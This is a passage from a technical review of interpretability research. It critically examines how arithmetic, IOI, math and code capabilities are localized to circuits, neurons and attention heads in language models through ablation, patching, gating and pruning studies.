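3. The other path combines the last digits. Features that respond to a 6 together with a 9 work like an entry in a memorised addition table, and they indicate a sum that ends in 5.
4. Both paths raise the logits of the answers that fit. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer. The model also doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the estimate already includes it.

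The two paths work independently, but the model needs both to answer reliably. Suppose the size path adds 3 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the digit path adds 3 to the logit of every number that ends in 5. Then the correct answer, 95, gets 6, and no other number gets more than 3. Without the digit path, ten numbers tie, and a guess among them is right 10% of the time. Without the size path, the 18 possible sums of two-digit numbers that end in 5 tie, and a guess is right about 6% of the time. Without either, all 179 possible sums tie. Measured by accuracy, the two paths look like an AND gate, with an interaction of about −85 points. Measured by the logit of 95, the interaction is zero, since each ablation lowers the logit by 3 and the joint ablation lowers it by 6. A test of additivity can thus give opposite results for the same pair of groups, depending on the measure of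 performance.

Both paths also start from the same two operands, so ablating the components that bring "36" to the end of the prompt would disable both.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a much finer division in four openly available models. Their main results come from Llama3-8B, on prompts that use one of the four basic operators, such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks. Each head copies information from one operand, or from the operator, to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model compute the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues mean-ablated everything else, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operators.

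Within those later MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) are enough for high faithfulness on each operator, for a total of 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. Addition and subtraction share these blocks, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain interval. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics. They matched neurons to heuristics automatically, by comparing the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts that satisfy a heuristic. Of the 3,200 neurons, 91% matched at least one. For "226 − 68 =", many such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they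 make it the highest.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons of one heuristic type and compared 100 prompts that satisfy the heuristic with 100 that don't. Ablation lowered accuracy by 29 points on average, from 95%, and accuracy fell more on the prompts that satisfy the heuristic. The comparison is well controlled because the same neurons are zeroed in both cases and only the prompts differ. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other heuristics apply to each prompt and still support the right answer.

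In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues identified which heuristics apply to a given prompt and ablated the neurons that fit those heuristics best. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of random neurons from heuristics that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero. The control is less convincing here because it compares the best-fitting neurons with random ones, so some of the difference may come from how strongly the chosen neurons act on any prompt.

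Llama3-8B's mistakes are consistent with its answers coming from a sum of weak contributions. Slightly more heuristic neurons apply to the prompts it gets wrong than to the prompts it gets right, but together those neurons add less to the correct answer's logit.

A compact algorithm could in principle replace the heuristics during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes such a change, called grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly switches to a general solution. Nikankin and colleagues did not see this in Pythia-6.9B, where the heuristics built up gradually. On average across checkpoints, 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy came from heuristic neurons that the checkpoint shared with the finished model. But the earliest checkpoint they studied could already do arithmetic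 well, so an earlier switch is possible.

These ablations show that groups of neurons are specific to numerical patterns, but not that the groups work independently. All the heuristics receive the operands through the same few attention heads. Some neurons, which Nikankin and colleagues call indirect heuristics, respond to a single operand and mostly pass information to later neurons instead of promoting an answer, so ablating them can disable other heuristics too. The faithfulness of 0.96 also depends on mean ablation over arithmetic prompts, which preserves whatever those prompts have in common.

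### Different prompts for the same task

Every addition prompt in these experiments has the same form. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked what happens to a circuit when the wording changes but the task stays the same. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks:

- IOI, with two or three people, in active or passive sentences, and with names or labels such as "Person X"
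- entity binding, where the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains
- addition, in symbols or in words
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list

They used attribution patching with integrated gradients to find a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then ran each circuit on the other variants. A circuit transfers from variant *i* to variant *j* if it is at least as faithful on *j* as *j*'s own circuit, within a margin for noise. The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

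| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Faithfulness dropped most clearly on entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With eight objects in eight boxes, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Researchers who tested only questions about the first object would have taken that circuit to be the model's mechanism for entity binding.

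Rai and colleagues take the table as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. The strongest support comes from the seven pairs where transfer fails in both directions. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, as they acknowledge, because the circuit for one variant may contain the circuit for the other plus some extra steps. In the string-editing experiments, for example, the copy circuit failed on other operations, while several of the circuits for those operations could copy. This doesn't imply that the model copies in two different ways.

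The proportion of edges that two circuits share is a weak guide to whether they work on each other's prompts. The median Jaccard index is 0.45 for pairs that fail in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. For the eight entity-binding positions in Qwen, it falls from 0.60–0.76 between neighbouring positions to 0.41 between the first and the eighth. All these values far exceed the 0.026 expected for two random sets that each contain 5% of the edges. Even circuits that fail on each other's prompts share many edges, and may lack only a small part of what those prompts require.

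A related experiment exposed a weakness of faithfulness as a metric, since one circuit scored well on two tasks even though each task's own circuit scored poorly on the other. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits on their own tasks. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding (worse than the corrupted baseline), and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

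The search averages attribution scores over all prompts, so it returns one circuit even if the prompts use different mechanisms. High faithfulness therefore cannot show that a task has one mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their individual attribution scores before searching. On a mixture of tasks in GPT-2 small, this separated IOI from sequence completion and put two-person, three-person and "Person X" versions of IOI into different groups, without using labels for which prompts belonged together. They regard the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

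### Searching for a second circuit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that even a single type of prompt can have more than one circuit. They kept the task fixed, found one circuit, and then searched for another while avoiding the first one's edges.

Their circuits have to work with every other edge set to zero, a harder condition than mean or counterfactual ablation. (They call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.) As in the string-editing experiments, they trained a mask, here over the edges of GPT-2 small. Training minimised a weighted sum of four penalties:

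$$F + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 O$$

The fidelity term *F* penalises circuits that do the task badly, and the sparsity term *S* penalises large ones. The completeness term *C* grows if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The new overlap term *O* penalises selecting edges from circuits found in earlier runs. The λ factors weight the last three terms relative to *F*.

On IOI, this produced circuits *A* and *B*, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues ran the rest of the model without *A*, it was right 46% of the time, which is about chance. Without *B*, the result was the same. The two circuits share 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammatical agreement, had an index between 5.1% and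 11.0%, with accuracies above 91%.

The two circuits share about twice as many edges as random sets of the same sizes would, even though the search penalised sharing. Random sets would share about 46 edges, for an index of 1.9%, while the circuits' index is 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe 4.1% as close to chance.

Twenty searches with the overlap penalty found IOI circuits that averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges are in all twenty circuits, or 0.15% of the 7,382 edges that are in at least one. These 11 edges look a good deal like a common core, although Chen and colleagues present the small overlap as evidence that the circuits don't converge on one. The 11 edges can do IOI on their own with over 90% accuracy. Twenty random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and they would cover about 14,300 different edges instead of 7,382.

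### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues considered this possibility and tried to rule it out. They looked for the smallest part of the 11-edge core that still works and found a chain of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 of layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of the edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

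The wiring suggests how such a small circuit can do the task. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the names it attends to. An attention head has separate inputs for computing its attention weights and for the content it averages, and the three-edge circuit keeps only the input for content. With the other inputs at zero, the head should attend equally to all earlier words. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers the logit of "John" more, which leaves "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names. In the intact model, the head's attention also depends on the rest of the residual stream, so the circuit would show what the head can do in isolation rather than what it normally does.

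Without the three edges, the search found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the usual mixture of IOI sentences. Chen and colleagues then split the sentences into those that mention the indirect object first ("When Mary and John went to the store") and those that mention it second. For each group, they found small, accurate circuits without the three edges. They conclude that the core seems indispensable only because IOI combines the two patterns.

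But splitting the data also makes the task easier. In the first half, the answer is always the first name in the sentence, and in the second half it is always the second name. A circuit can get every answer right by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting that "John" occurs twice. Such circuits would show that the model can copy a name without the three edges, but not that it can find the indirect object without them.

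### Many circuits without spare mechanisms

The model could not do IOI without *A*, even though *A* and *B* each do the task alone. When Chen and colleagues removed *A*, the remaining model performed at chance despite still having 93% of *B*'s edges.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Five edges each add 1 to the right name's lead over the wrong name, and the rest of the model subtracts 3, so the full model has a lead of 2 and answers correctly. Any two of the five edges also give a lead of 2 without the rest of the model, so there are ten two-edge circuits, some with no edge in common. Removing one edge from the full model reduces the lead to 1, and the answer is still right. Removing two reduces it to zero, a tie. Every two-edge circuit is therefore sufficient alone and necessary in the full model, even though the full model needs at least four of the five edges to answer correctly.

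Chen and colleagues prove more generally that different sets of edges can produce the same answer, assuming that the edges' contributions add up approximately and that the right answer leads by some margin. There are more than 10<sup>1,900</sup> ways to choose 1,000 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, so different choices are bound to give nearly the same total, and the margin keeps small differences in the total from changing the answer. This result leads them to the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, the view that several structurally distinct circuits with little overlap are all faithful to the same task.

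The proof and the experiments make a strong case against calling any one sparse circuit *the* mechanism for a task. They give less support to the claim that the alternative circuits are separate mechanisms when the model runs normally. The ten circuits in the invented example are ten ways of choosing from the same five contributions, so counting them reveals little about how the model's computation is organised.

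### Self-repair

Some models contain backup components whose role becomes visible only when other components are disabled. The standard example is the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which contribute little until researchers ablate the ordinary name movers. *The Hydra Effect* describes similar compensation after the ablation of a whole layer.

Self-repair is the difference between what a component contributed directly and what the model loses without it. If a head directly adds 3 to the logit difference and ablating it lowers the difference by only 1, later components have made up for the other 2. The ablation effect would then understate the head's direct contribution by two-thirds.

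Part of the compensation can come from normalisation alone, even if no other component changes its output. For example, a residual stream might have two perpendicular contributions, 3 from head *A* and 4 from the rest of the model, both favouring the right answer. The size of the stream is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the score is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4, of which *A* supplies 0.6. Without *A*, the size is 4 and the score is 4/4 = 1. The score falls by 0.4 rather than 0.6 because normalisation increases the rest of the model's contribution from 0.8 to 1.

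Chen and colleagues say their alternative circuits differ from backups because backups respond to ablation, whereas the alternative circuits are already active in the intact model. Their main test cannot establish this difference because it sets more than 96% of the edges to zero, which gives the remaining components inputs that they never receive in normal operation. One could separate the two cases by measuring how much each edge of *B* contributes in the intact model and again after *A* is removed. If *B* is a backup, its edges would contribute much more after the removal.

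### Redundancy, competition and under-determined searches

Redundant groups can replace each other, so they show the positive interaction of an OR gate. The name movers and their backups come close to this pattern, but circuits *A* and *B* do not. The search that produced *A* and *B* was very unlikely to find redundant groups. If *B* could replace *A*, the model would still do the task without *A*, and the completeness term would therefore penalise *A*.

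Competing groups favour different answers, so ablating one can raise accuracy. A circuit that leaves out a competitor can also outperform the full model, giving a faithfulness above 1. Rai and colleagues cite an earlier study of code completion in which models failed to balance parentheses when faulty mechanisms outweighed sound ones. Two searches can return different circuits if only one includes some of the opposing components. GPT-2 small's negative name movers probably cause such differences on IOI.

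An under-determined search returns different circuits because its criteria don't single one out. The model may have a single, widely distributed mechanism, with each run finding a different part of it that passes the test. If the search is under-determined, changing its criteria should change how much the circuits overlap, and Chen and colleagues found this with another search method, Edge Pruning. The lowest Jaccard index between two circuits from different random starts was 0.064 when they required only the right choice on IOI, and 0.34 when they required the circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every token. The model and the prompts were the same, so much of the variety came from the weaker criterion. Other methods were also sensitive to arbitrary choices. Chen and colleagues got different IOI circuits from one automated method when they changed the order in which it visited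 the heads of a layer, and from attribution patching when they changed the names in the sentences.

If two searches on IOI can return circuits that share only 4% of their edges, a 4% overlap between a math circuit and a reading circuit is no evidence that math and reading use different parts of the model. The comparison needs a baseline from the same method, run several times on each task with different random starts and prompt samples. Differences between circuits can be attributed to the tasks only if circuits for the same task consistently overlap more than circuits for different tasks.

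## Small sets of attention heads behind math and code scores

Most circuit searches need prompts that share a template, often with a corrupted version of each. Word problems and programming exercises rarely come in that form, so researchers often use the cruder test of ablating attention heads and measuring how far a benchmark score falls. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that ablating five heads can reduce a model's math score by about half or more, while its scores on general benchmarks hardly change.

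The experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 512 to 1,920 heads each. The main math benchmark is GSM8K, a set of school word problems that the model solves in writing, and a second, Arithmetic, contains bare calculations. The code benchmarks are MBPP and HumanEval, where the model writes short Python programs. The general score is the average of four benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC Challenge (science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

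### Finding five heads with a hundred evaluations

The obvious method is a greedy search, which ablates each head in turn, selects the one whose removal lowers the score most, and repeats the process with that head already removed. Finding five heads this way in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024, takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations of the model on a set of questions. A one-shot version tests each head once and selects the five whose removal lowers the score most, which takes 1,024 evaluations. Bair and colleagues used 100 or 200, as described below.

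1. Pick a random subset of heads, between 1% and 5% of the model, and set their outputs to zero. Balance the subsets so that each head is missing about equally often.
2. Record the model's accuracy on about 100 questions from the benchmark.
3. Repeat with other subsets, 100 or 200 times in all.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing.
5. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

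Let *y<sub>i</sub>* be the accuracy in run *i*, and let Φ<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if run *i* ablates head *j* and 0 otherwise. The regression, known as the Lasso, finds

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

where *M* is the number of runs, β<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy with nothing ablated, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the change in accuracy from losing head *j*. With 100 runs and 1,024 unknown coefficients, many different values of *x* would fit the data perfectly. The last term penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, so the Lasso prefers an explanation in which only a few heads matter.

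The method assumes *sparsity*, meaning that only a few heads make much difference to the task, and that the effects of those heads approximately add. The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise. If both assumptions hold, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to *k* log(*N*/*k*), for *k* important heads out of *N*. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For five important heads out of 1,024, the number of runs is about 27 times some constant.

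The GSM8K search on Llama-3.1-8B collected little data on each head. Each of its 100 runs ablated 2% of the heads, or about 20, so the search removed each head only about twice. The quoted number of evaluations also excludes those needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with each of 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads ablated. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 evaluations, more than the one-shot greedy search needs.

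### What the model loses with five heads

The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after Bair and colleagues ablated the five heads found for each benchmark. The brackets give the fall as a percentage of the intact model's score.

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 (69%) | 6.9 (21%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 (62%) | 10.4 (23%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 (52%) | 11.7 (20%) |
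| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 (50%) | 49.0 (91%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 (73%) | 34.9 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 (51%) | 36.0 (100%) |

Ablating the math heads lowered the general score by at most 1.3 points, and ablating the code heads lowered it by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The 3.7-point drop is an average for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose score fell by 9 points on HellaSwag and by less than 1 on MMLU.

Math depends heavily on a few heads in all six models, but code does only in the Qwen models. The complete loss on code in Qwen-2.5-14B could mean that its ability to program depends on five heads. It could also mean that the ablation broke something more basic, such as the format of the answer, because a program that won't run fails every test even if its approach is sensible.

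The table gives little support for Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localize capabilities more strongly. The GSM8K drop in Llama-3.2-1B is small mainly because the intact model scores only 32.9%. As a share of the intact score, the loss shrinks with size in the Llama models and is largest in the middle-sized Qwen model.

As a control, Bair and colleagues ablated five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B. This lowered GSM8K by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and MBPP by 1.2 points. On the necessity measure Li and Subramani use, the math heads score about 0.44 and the code heads about 0.18. Ablating random heads lowered the four general benchmarks by 1.1 points on average, as much as ablating the math heads did, so the math heads are no more important to those benchmarks than five random heads.

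The random heads came from anywhere in the model and were not matched by layer. This matters because a head in the middle layers might be more important for math than one near the output, whatever its function. The one-shot greedy search partly addresses this problem for math, because it tested every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately. It ranked L16H21 (head 21 of layer 16, counting from zero) and L15H13 highest on GSM8K, so each affected the score more than any other head in its layer. Together they account for a 35% drop in GSM8K. The Qwen models, where the code results are most dramatic, had no random control.

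Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results in Llama-3.1-8B, lowering its GSM8K score by 36.3 points. The damage is therefore not mainly a side effect of feeding zeros to later layers.

The format of the benchmarks could explain part of the contrast between math and general scores. On the four general benchmarks, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. GSM8K requires a long written solution, which one wrong step can ruin. This may be why ablating even random heads lowers its score by 6 points. The Arithmetic benchmark largely rules out this explanation for math, because it also compares the probabilities of given answers and its score fell even further than GSM8K's. There is no similar check for code, because both code benchmarks require the model to write a program. The best available comparison would be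 to test GSM8K with the code heads ablated and MBPP with the math heads ablated, but the detailed results leave both entries blank. The results therefore show that math and code heads are separate from heads for general question answering, but not how separate they are from each other.

### From word problems to bare sums

If the heads serve math in general, those found on one math benchmark should matter for another. In Llama-3.1-8B they do, as these drops in percentage points show:

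| Heads found on | GSM8K | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 60.2 |
| Arithmetic | 37.2 | 67.2 |

The two searches each returned five heads, with L16H21 and L15H13 in both sets. Transfer between the code benchmarks was about as strong relative to the original effect, but that effect was much weaker. Removing the heads found on MBPP lowered the HumanEval score by 15.9 points, or 23%, and the MBPP score by 20%.

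The effect did not transfer in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the GSM8K heads lowered its GSM8K score by 22.8 points but its Arithmetic score by only 2.0, and the lists of heads for the two benchmarks don't overlap. The same method on the same two benchmarks thus suggests a shared group of heads in one model and unrelated groups in another.

In earlier work on arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues had found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first operand and L15H13 to the second. This explains why removing heads selected on word problems does more damage to plain arithmetic. A word problem contains several small calculations, and a model that cannot combine the right numbers will get them wrong even if it processes the story correctly.

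It also makes "math heads" too broad a name. The results are consistent with the heads only fetching numbers for a calculation, without helping to work out which calculation a problem requires. One could test this by ablating the two heads and asking the model to write the expression that solves a problem without evaluating it. If the model did this as well as before, the drop in its GSM8K score would be due to arithmetic alone.

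### Universal heads

The search often returned heads that almost every task needs. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads and removed them from the lists before measuring specificity. They found three or four in each Llama model and one each in the two larger Qwen models, all in the first two layers. Ablating a single one in Llama-3.1-8B changed the scores as follows, in percentage points:

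| Head | Math | Code | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | −37.9 |
| L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −25.8 |
| L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −13.2 |

The model fails in a different way without these heads. With L1H29 missing, it often repeated one sentence on GSM8K, and on MBPP it always returned a function that tests whether a number is prime, whatever the problem asked for. L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it helps other heads attend there when they have no information to retrieve.

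Excluding such heads is reasonable when looking for math-specific ones, but the resulting list doesn't show which heads matter most for math. In Llama-3.1-8B, a ranking by effect alone would begin with L1H29 and L1H31, which are not on the list of math heads. Removing either one lowers the GSM8K score twice as much as removing all five math heads together.

Whether a head counts as universal or specific also depends on which tasks are compared. Ablating L1H31 wipes out the Arithmetic and HumanEval scores and lowers HellaSwag by 47.8 points, but it lowers MMLU by only 0.2 points. A study that used MMLU as its only control would have wrongly reported that this single head was specific to math and code. The opposite mistake is also possible, because Bair and colleagues found single heads in the two smaller Llama models that affect almost only multiple-choice knowledge tests.

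### How stable and how additive the lists are

Searches consistently find two of the Llama-3.1-8B math heads, but much of the remaining list varies between searches. Bair and colleagues compared their method with the one-shot greedy search on GSM8K, averaging over three random seeds. Their method's top five heads included a third of the greedy top five with 100 evaluations and 53% with 300. Both figures are far above the 0.5% expected by chance, but typically only two or three heads in a list of five would also appear in another method's list. They attribute this to the steep decline in importance after the first two heads.

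Four search methods each returned a list of attention heads for MBPP, a coding benchmark, and only L24H31 appeared on all four lists. Since searches for the same capability return such different lists, the lack of overlap between the math and code lists is no evidence that the two capabilities use separate heads.

The additivity assumption has less support than the search results. In one GSM8K run, Bair and colleagues ablated the five heads cumulatively. Ablating the first head lowered the score by 28.1 points, and adding the other four one at a time lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points, for a total of 48.4. If the effects added up and the ranking were right, each head should lower the score by less than the one before, but the losses grew after the first head. Either the regression ranked the lower heads badly, or some of them matter more once the others are gone, as backup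 components do.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a method that estimates interactions between heads as well as their individual effects. On questions about American history in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions made up a markedly larger part of the heads' influence in deep layers than in early ones, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Bair and colleagues ran this method on GSM8K and found no advantage in modelling interactions. With 500 evaluations, it found five heads whose removal lowered the score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 points for their own method with 300 evaluations. But they only had enough compute to run it on layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads with the largest individual effects. A linear method can easily find heads like these because the rest of the model does not compensate for their removal.

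The search is much less likely to find redundant heads, such as two that can each do the same job. If each run ablates a random 2% of the heads, only about one run in 2,500 ablates both. A search with 100 runs therefore has a 4% chance of including such a run, and the regression would usually give both heads a coefficient of zero.

The five heads are necessary for the math score, but they don't form a complete circuit. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and ablated most of the others. The model performed poorly, so the heads depend on much of the rest of the model.

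### A gate on every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, start from the opposite end and ask how many heads a model can do without. They multiply the output of each head by a gate *G*, a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact), and train the gates while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

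The first term rewards gates that make the correct text *y* likely after the prompt *x*. The second gently pushes gates open when λ is positive and closed when λ is negative, using the inverse sigmoid function with its values capped.

Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without this push, then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with a push towards open (*G*⁺) and once with a push towards closed (*G*⁻). Comparing these two fits sorts the heads into three roles. A *facilitating* head stays open even when pushed to close, an *interfering* head stays closed even when pushed to open, and an *irrelevant* head moves in whichever direction it is pushed. Consistent with these roles, ablating facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, ablating interfering heads raised it, and ablating irrelevant heads left it about the same.

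They applied the method to four Llama models and three tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination. The tasks were math problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax and questions that call for common sense. On average, 53% of heads were facilitating for math, 26% for syntax and 27% for common sense. Which heads these were varied a good deal between seeds:

| Task | Facilitating with all ten seeds | Facilitating with at least one |
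|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Math | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

The ranges cover the four models. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sparse subsets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. They describe this as low modularity. For example, with the redundant pair from the last subsection, pressure to close gates would lead one run to keep the first head's gate open and close the second's, and another run to do the reverse. Each head would then look facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others.

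Instability between seeds could also come from an under-determined search, and a rough calculation partly separates the two explanations. If each run chose 26% of the heads at random for syntax, about 95% of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten runs and almost none in all ten. The observed figures are around 70% and 1%, which is only somewhat more agreement than chance. For math, choosing 53% at random would make only 0.2% of heads facilitating in every run, compared with the 18–38% observed. Math therefore has a substantial core of heads required in every solution, while the claim of many interchangeable subsets fits syntax much better.

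This core is far larger than five heads, containing about 260 in Llama-3.1-8B, or 25% of the model's heads. The two results are compatible because they come from different conditions. Bair and colleagues removed a few heads from an otherwise intact model, so they missed heads that had backups. Nam and colleagues looked for the heads a model still needs after as many others as possible have been removed, including most of the backups. They also scored the probability of an entire written solution, which depends on English, mathematical notation and step-by-step reasoning as well as correct arithmetic. Together, the results suggest that math capability relies on hundreds of heads, a few of which have no backup. Both studies left the MLP blocks running, so they don't show whether any of these groups would work without them.

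A variant of the method looks for separate groups directly by training one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used six word tasks, such as giving the plural of a noun, and presented each either through ten examples or through a written instruction with one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. With gates trained to preserve performance with examples and destroy it with instructions, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates trained the opposite way left accuracy at 0% with examples but only 21% with instructions. The gates preserved the ability to work from examples on four of the six tasks and the ability to follow instructions on three. The two ways of recognising a task are partly separable, but on some tasks they share heads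 that are also needed to perform the task.

### Heads that lower the score

At most 1.3% of heads interfere consistently for any model and task in these experiments, but some can affect scores a good deal. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, a follow-up to the compressed sensing work, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for up to three heads whose ablation raises a score. They ablated every head alone, took the ten whose ablation helped most, tried all pairs and triples among them, and tested the best set on new questions. Ablating the best set raised Arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5% in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raised Arithmetic by 6.3 points and MBPP by 5.2. The other gains, across three models and four benchmarks, were between 1.3 and 2.5 points.

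Training might be expected to eliminate heads that do harm. Nguyen and colleagues show with a small attention model why it need not. The model learns two equally common tasks that share an input *U*, which is randomly +1 or −1. Task *A* should ignore *U*, whereas task *B* should multiply it by *a*. If the model has to use one coefficient *w* for both tasks, its average squared error from this input is

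$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-w)^2$$

which is smallest at *w* = *a*/2. Each task then has an error of *a*²/4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training concentrates such a contested input in particular heads. Ablating those heads sets *w* to zero, so the error on task *A* disappears and the error on task *B* quadruples to *a*². The model was already at the best compromise, yet losing a head improves one of its tasks.

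They don't claim that this happens in SmolLM3, but the toy model shows how two capabilities can depend on each other without either needing the other's output. The capabilities compete for the same head, and a search for the most negative coefficients on task *A* would never list that head.

### Grammar, equations and word problems in Gemma

*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) defines a group of heads to include redundancy. The group is the smallest set such that, after the whole set is removed from the model, adding back any *K* of its heads restores performance to a threshold. With *K* = 10, they searched Gemma-9B twenty times for each of three tasks: spotting agreement errors such as "that actresses", checking equations, and checking the answers to short word problems.

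Grammar relied mostly on heads in the first seven layers, word problems on two bands of layers, and equations on heads throughout the model. Chowdhary and colleagues compared the heads that the searches selected most often for each task, using the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either). With a loose cut-off, the index for grammar and equations was about 20%. With a stricter one, it was about 9% for grammar and equations and about 10% for equations and word problems. The most frequently selected heads, which they call super-heads, hardly overlapped between tasks.

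The researchers take this as evidence that each task has dedicated heads, even the two that involve numbers. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because smaller sets overlap less by chance and the difference between 10% and 9% means little. The threshold is also low, since a group has to recover only a quarter of what the model lost when the most important layers were removed. For equations, that is a score of 0.66, compared with 0.99 for the intact model and 0.50 for guessing.

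Chowdhary and colleagues score how well a separately trained classifier can tell right examples from wrong ones using the model's final-layer activations, rather than scoring the model's answers. A head could make right and wrong examples easier to distinguish without affecting those answers. They also acknowledge that the selected heads varied between searches and that each task may have several equivalent circuits, in line with the gating results.

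### Heads or MLP neurons?

Earlier pruning experiments suggested that attention was the wrong place to look for groups specific to one capability. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict other text. They scored each neuron by its average absolute activation on code divided by its average on general text, and deleted the 2% with the highest scores. They repeated the scoring and deletion up to fifty times to allow for self-repair.

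They did this separately for neurons in the MLP blocks and for "attention neurons", the individual entries of the vectors that heads produce. The table shows the largest gap they reached between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text, in percentage points.

| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
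| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

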